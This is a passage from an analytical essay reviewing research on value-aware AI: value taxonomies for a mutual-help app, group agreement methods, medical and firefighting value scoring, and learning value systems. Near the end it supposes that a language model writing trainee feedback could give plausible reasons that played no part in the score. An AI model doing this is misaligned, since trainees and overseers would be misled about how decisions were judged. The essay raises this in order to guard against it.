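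Swapping requests and offers would correct the direction, but the condition still wouldn't measure balance. A measure of balance should be highest when the two numbers are equal, yet someone who offers help fifty times and asks once would score higher than someone who does each ten times. The printed formula also gives no ratio for a member who has never offered help, and that is the person the mothers were worried about. A ratio for the whole community can also hide unfairness between members. The two people in the example above look balanced when counted together, because they make twelve requests and twelve offers between them.

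The choice of max R also affects the result. With a maximum of 5, a satisfaction of 0.5 means three requests for every offer. If the engineers chose 21 instead, the same behaviour would score 0.1, and the community's alignment would fall from 0.475 to 0.275. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns more generally that functions combining several values need careful interpretation, because their results depend on the units of measurement.

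### Who writes the conditions, and what they leave out

In Osman and d'Inverno's account, the people affected discuss and agree on the abstract ideas, and then engineers define the properties. This makes the engineers intermediaries, like the designers in value-sensitive design, and their decisions determine the score. A single mother reading the taxonomy would see "balanced give and take" and approve, but she would have to read the formula to discover that it rewards greed.

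On the other hand, anyone can read the formula, find the mistake and correct it, which would be much harder if the system held only the label "fairness". The longer paper suggests that software could propose parts of a taxonomy from people's past behaviour, which those people could then approve or reject. To catch a reversed condition, they would need to see worked cases, such as the scores of two imaginary members, as well as labels.

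Even a correct condition captures only part of a value. p₃ counts tasks, so an afternoon in a hospital waiting room counts the same as a trip to buy milk. The taxonomy includes fair reward because some tasks demand more than others, but fair reward has no property node and so doesn't affect the alignment score. p₁ counts offers, so a member could keep a good record by offering help when nobody needs it. Counting only accepted offers, as p₂ does, would prevent that but bring back the problem of the willing volunteer whom nobody chooses.

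A formal representation can also leave out how values relate to each other. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises methods that infer a single measure of subjective value from people's choices. Its example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated. If a program has no record that vaccination is a means of avoiding flu, it can't infer that she values being free of flu. A taxonomy does better than a single number because it keeps several ideas separate and links them, but its links mean "more general than" rather than "a means to".

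Osman and d'Inverno don't clearly separate the two in discussing the psychologist Meg Rohan's example of a person who values power and wants a new car to maintain social superiority. They would place owning a car below power as a property node. But owning a car isn't a kind of power. If the person found that a title impressed people more, the car would stop mattering, and the taxonomy would not show why.

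### Agreeing on one taxonomy

Osman and d'Inverno leave open how a group should arrive at its taxonomy, but they expect the answer to depend on the setting. A company might define the values of its robot, a hospital might leave the decision to an elected board, and uHelp's users might vote. To combine individual views, they suggest a method by Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues that calculates a single compromise, favouring either the highest total satisfaction or the most equal distribution of it. In their example, they use this method to set the group's importance for each property node and use averaging for the rest. The method doesn't resolve disagreements about which nodes and edges belong in the taxonomy.

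A single compromise may also represent nobody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, who had funding from Osman's VAE project, allow for several agreements instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Each person rates how well every option serves every value, gives each value a weight, and sets a limit on how far they are willing to move.
2. The program links people whose views are within each other's limits.
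3. In each round, everyone moves towards the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls them back towards their original view. This force is stronger for the values they care about most.
4. Links break when two people are too far apart and form when they come close enough. People who remain connected end up with shared ratings and weights.

They tried it on data from 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about six energy policies. With the widest limits, everyone ended up in one group. Narrower limits produced 3 groups, then 8, then 45, many of them with a single member. In the version with 8 groups, one group's top choice was for Súdwest-Fryslân to become the sustainable energy provider for the whole country and another group ranked that option last, a conflict that a single ranking would have hidden.

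Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their method produced agreements closer to people's own views than Lera-Leri's method did. Much of that gain follows automatically from using smaller groups, which need less compromise, and a group of one needs no compromise. The experiment didn't test whether people would accept the agreements. The researchers set the limits of what counted as acceptable, based on the distances between participants' views, and used the same limits for everyone.

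Their second trial, on survey data from 36 European countries, produced a more religious group and a more permissive one. According to the paper, the religious group rated divorce and parenting by homosexual couples more favourably than the permissive group. The result is so unlikely that a label was probably swapped or a scale reversed.

Several agreements are enough if each group can follow its own. The single mothers and the older people's volunteers can do this because they are separate communities within uHelp. A municipality may be able to offer different energy policies in different areas, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest. But if half of the single mothers wanted p₁ and the other half wanted p₃, the app would still need one rule for whether a mother in the first half may ask a mother in the second for help.

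*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a society as having one shared meaning for each value and several groups that weight the values differently. This suits disputes about whether cost matters more than landscape. For fairness in uHelp, members would have to negotiate the shared meaning, unless they first put all their interpretations into one taxonomy and then argued about the weights.

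## What is value-aware AI, and how far has it been tried?

Osman brought her work on norms and on the meaning of values together under one aim in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (2025). She defines value-aware AI as a system that meets three demands:

1. It identifies and understands a human's value system. For a group, it must also combine the members' value systems into one or help them agree on one.
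2. It abides by that value system, in the decisions of single agents and in the norms of a multiagent system.
3. It explains behaviour, its own and that of others, in terms of the value system.

Value alignment requires only that a system abide by values, which it can do without understanding or explaining anything. The tool-lending app, which refuses new loans to anyone with an overdue tool, treats members fairly by their own standards, but only because a programmer added that rule. If the members decide that fairness should make allowances for illness, the app cannot detect that the rule now falls short. It also cannot show a refused borrower which value the refusal serves.

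Osman also wants to make people more aware of the values in their own behaviour. In her medical and firefighting work, the software shows professionals which values an action promotes, and they decide what to do. Because they can overrule a bad score, this is safer to start with than a system that acts by itself.

### VALAWAI and VAE

The European Innovation Council put €3.93 million into VALAWAI, which was due to run from October 2022 to September 2026 with CSIC as coordinator and Osman as lead scientist. According to VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements*, Sony Europe led the work on social media, the Italian Institute of Technology and Ghent University worked on social robots, and Osman's institute and the Hospital del Mar research institute in Barcelona worked on medical protocols.

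The project's official aim goes further than Osman's definition, which requires nothing like consciousness and in which the values belong to people. CORDIS's *Value-aware AI for human moral decisions*, an entry in the European Commission's research database, calls for a component with "the same function as human moral consciousness". The AI would acquire a value system, use it to decide which actions are acceptable, and be aware of its users' value systems. Its architecture draws on the global neuronal workspace, a theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

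CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers the project up to March 2025. By then the partners had defined the architecture and begun collecting data and running focus groups, but they were still setting up the experiments on harm from existing AI. The results came mostly from the other partners, who found, for instance, that the moral values people express on social media help distinguish viewpoints on immigration more finely. As the project neared its final phase, the European Innovation Council still listed real-world validation as remaining work.

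Osman coordinated VAE, a €1.9 million Spanish project that ran from December 2022 to November 2024. She also co-led RHYMAS, a €76,351 project on simulations for emergency training.

### Asking doctors what their values mean

The medical work concerns four standard bioethical principles: beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues (2024) first tried to define these principles by talking to three doctors at Hospital del Mar over several months. This gave them thirteen facts about a patient that bear on benefit and harm, such as pain, frailty and independence in daily life. The process was slow and reflected the views of only three people.

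They treat benefit and harm as matters of outcome. In the simplest formula they consider, a program subtracts each number after treatment from the number before it and adds up the differences, with lower numbers meaning better health. Suppose an operation takes a patient's pain from 2 to 0 but raises frailty from 1 to 2. The total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the operation promotes beneficence. A doctor who thinks frailty matters three times as much as pain would get 2 − 3 = −1. To find out which formula fits the views of a larger group, the researchers designed a study:

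1. Five professionals review 75 real cases, 15 each, and pick out those where a treatment might promote one value and demote another.
2. The researchers vary the details of these cases to make about 150 realistic synthetic ones.
3. Ten doctors and nurses each take 15 synthetic cases, with the diagnosis, and predict how the treatment will change the patient.
4. Each of them then judges 45 different cases, this time without the diagnosis. For every value, they mark whether the treatment promotes it, demotes it or doesn't affect it, or that they don't know. Three people judge each case, which makes 450 judgements per value.
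5. An evolutionary search builds formulas from the patient data and the four arithmetic operations. It looks for the one that best fits the answers, with a penalty for length.

This is a plan, and the paper contains no questionnaire answers or fitted formulas, although its conclusion describes the study as "conducted".

The design's measure of autonomy also needs repair. The doctors named three norms for autonomy: inform patients, respect their wishes, and don't coerce them. The three variables meant to represent these norms record whether the patient understood the instructions, was informed about the treatments, and decided freely. None records whether the doctors did what the patient decided. If they operated on a well-informed patient who had freely refused surgery, all three variables would still be at their maximum.

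The search has a different fault, which is that its grammar lets a formula include the participants' own answer as a variable. The shortest formula that fits perfectly is then the answer itself, which is useless for a new case, so the search has to exclude that variable.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also expect that the diagnosis doesn't affect whether a treatment promotes a value. Their questionnaire can't test this properly, because it hides the diagnosis from the people judging. They would need to show some cases both with and without the diagnosis. For justice, they found no variables, because judging whether a treatment is just means comparing it with what similar patients received.

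### Policies on poverty, and negotiation

In the poverty study's simulation, discriminatory policies led to greater inequality of wealth. Montes, Curto and colleagues (2023) first proposed the model in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making*. It was designed to show how aporophobia, the fear and rejection of poor people, affects poverty when it is part of a city's laws, and Barcelona was to be the first case. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) then built the model in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, and specialised NGOs helped them classify policies as discriminatory or not. Osman is a co-author of both papers.

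However, inequality can rise without poverty rising. If the rich get richer and the poor stay where they are, the number of people who can't afford food doesn't change. The results also depend heavily on how the simulated people respond to a policy, as in the tax society. IIIA-CSIC plans to compare Barcelona with Johannesburg and New York, and then search for norms that reduce both discrimination and poverty.

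The work on negotiation is at an earlier stage. Automated negotiators usually try to get the best deal for their own side. Laura Rodriguez Cima, Dave de Jonge and Osman propose that they should also consider social values such as fairness and equality. If two programs can split a benefit 9 to 1 or 6 to 5, one that considers only its own gain holds out for the 9, while one that gives equality enough weight offers the 6 to 5 split. Osman describes the approach but gives no figures for how well it works. She also describes a method, developed with Montes and Sierra, that lets an agent judge a norm by another agent's values, which could help agents negotiate over the norms themselves.

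### Training firefighters

Fire services differ in their values. Many in Ecuador emphasise self-sacrifice, while the Catalan brigade makes the firefighter's own safety a core value. Recruits learn such values mostly in classrooms and may not apply them under pressure. *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes a simulator that scores each decision against the brigade's values.

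Their scenario is a fire in a block of flats with four people inside. A state consists of the fire's intensity, the number of people left, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health, which makes 400 possible states. With members of the Catalan brigade, they chose two values that often conflict. Professionalism means following procedure, including the rules on safety, and proximity means responding quickly to the community's needs. The trainee has five actions:

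| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate one person | 1 in safe conditions, falling to 0 in the worst | 1 |
| Contain the fire (one level down) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress it aggressively (two levels down) | 0.6, or 0.3 if the equipment isn't ready | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | 1 | −0.5 |

Osman and colleagues score actions rather than their outcomes, which has odd effects. A pointless action, such as evacuating an empty building, scores −1 on both values.

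Suppose the fire is moderate, the trainee is unprepared, and the fire doesn't grow by itself. A trainee who starts evacuating at once loses two levels of health on the first trip and collapses on the second, leaving two people inside. Both trips score 1 for proximity, for a total of 2. A more careful trainee updates their knowledge, prepares the equipment, contains the fire twice and evacuates everyone, which scores −0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 4 = 3.8. The careful trainee has the higher total but a lower average per action, 0.48 compared with 1.

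So the choice between total and average matters a great deal. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) uses the average for finite paths, as the 2019 alignment measure did. For paths that may never end, it multiplies the score of each successive action by a further discount factor, so later actions count for less. With a factor below about 0.9, the trainee who collapses comes out ahead on proximity again.

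That paper also shows how to compute protocols for several values at once. A protocol gives every action in every state a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory). The program looks for Pareto-optimal protocols, meaning that no alternative serves one value better without serving another worse, and the organisation picks one of them. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to pursue several separate rewards, already has algorithms for this search.

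In the fire scenario, simple addition leaves only two best options if the fire doesn't grow. One scores 7.1 for professionalism and 3.8 for proximity, and the other scores 6.9 and 4.1. They differ only in whether the trainee contains the last of the fire or suppresses it aggressively. The scenario is meant to pose a dilemma between going in now and preparing first, but the dilemma disappears because nobody can rescue all four people without preparing at some point, and the totals don't reward speed. A growing fire or a discount factor would bring it back. A brigade should choose the discount factor as carefully as its values, since the factor determines how urgent a rescue is.

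Osman and colleagues have implemented the system and run it with simulated firefighters. They hope to test it with the Catalan brigade, but there is no evidence yet on whether it changes what trainees do.

### Should people state their values or should machines learn them?

Osman combines the two. She thinks a system should learn what a value means from the people concerned, by asking them or watching what they do, because the meaning depends on context. Income inequality, for example, has many competing formulas, and no engineer can know in advance which one a community has in mind. But she also wants the system to store what it learns as an explicit definition that it can use in reasoning and explanations. The hospital study does this by turning doctors' judgements into a readable formula. In firefighting, where data on behaviour are scarce, the researchers got the definitions from experts.

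Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, contrast explicit methods like Osman's with implicit ones, which rely on patterns in data and never represent a value directly. They agree with Osman that abstract values need concrete definitions. Two people who both value the good of the community may still disagree about a polluting factory, one defending it for the jobs and the other opposing it for the pollution. But they warn that abstract values are hard to quantify.

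Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who also had funding from VAE, rely more on learning. Their *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has two test cases, Osman's firefighter scenario and a choice of routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from people's behaviour what rewards they seem to be pursuing. Its basic difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a firefighter who always prepares before going in may care about procedure or may be afraid.

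Comparisons provide more information. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, people compare two courses of action and say which is better by each value and which is better overall. The program learns what the values mean from the answers about single values, and learns their weights from the overall answers. For example, a firefighter choosing between the two best rescues in the fire scenario might prefer the one with 6.9 and 4.1, giving up 0.2 of professionalism for 0.3 of proximity. If the two weights add up to 1, the weight on proximity must then be above 0.4. Further comparisons narrow the range.

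This could save much of the labour of the hospital interviews, and it keeps the values separate, unlike methods that learn a single reward. But the result is harder to read than Osman's table of five actions, which fits on a page and which a fire officer can dispute. The meaning of a value becomes a score for each action in each state, which is up to 2,000 numbers in the fire scenario.

The method requires people to share the meanings of values, and the paper gives medicine as an example of a field where they do. But Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want to repeat their questionnaire elsewhere to see whether the meanings differ between hospitals and countries. If they do, a single learned meaning would misrepresent some of the doctors. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both of their methods only against simulations, where they could compare the results with a right answer that nobody would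 know beforehand for real firefighters.

### Language models

Osman's group has so far treated large language models mainly as possible tools. Osman lists a doctoral project by Shuxian Pan on using such models to formalise norms from text. Osman and Sierra had assigned this translation step to software in 2018. The hospital researchers were exploring the use of ChatGPT to produce synthetic patient cases, with experts still guiding it. Among the project's other partners, Giulio Antonio Abbo and Tony Belpaeme of Ghent have studied the models themselves. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* lists their papers on social values in language models and on whether models that process images can detect values.

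None of the trials in medicine, poverty policy, firefighting or negotiation tests whether a language model follows a value system, and their methods would not transfer easily to language models. The firefighter simulator can score every decision because it has 400 states and five actions, but a conversation has no fixed list of states and actions.

A language model might instead help judge conditions that require interpreting documents and live conversations. One such condition, needed to judge autonomy, is whether a consent form and a talk with the doctor left the patient properly informed. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave this to the medical team because it requires such interpretation. Before a hospital let a model do it, someone would have to compare the model's judgements with the doctors'.

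### Explaining behaviour by values

Osman acknowledges that research on explanation, the last of her three demands, "remains underdeveloped". She plans to base explanations on her symbolic representation of values. In the firefighter paper's example, the simulator might tell a trainee who went in immediately that the decision showed commitment to the victims (the value of proximity), but that going in before confirming the team's readiness was a problem for professionalism.

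That explanation doesn't match the scoring rules. The professionalism score for an evacuation depends on the fire, the trainee's knowledge and whether anyone is left inside. It doesn't depend on readiness, so preparing the equipment first would not by itself change a trainee's score for going in. The score also never falls below 0 while there is someone to rescue, so even the most reckless rescue counts as neutral rather than as a breach of professionalism.

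Osman and colleagues suggest that language models could later write this feedback. A model could easily give reasons that, like those in the example, are sensible but played no part in the score. Because the scoring rules are explicit, a program could check each reason against the conditions that determined the score before the trainee sees the feedback.
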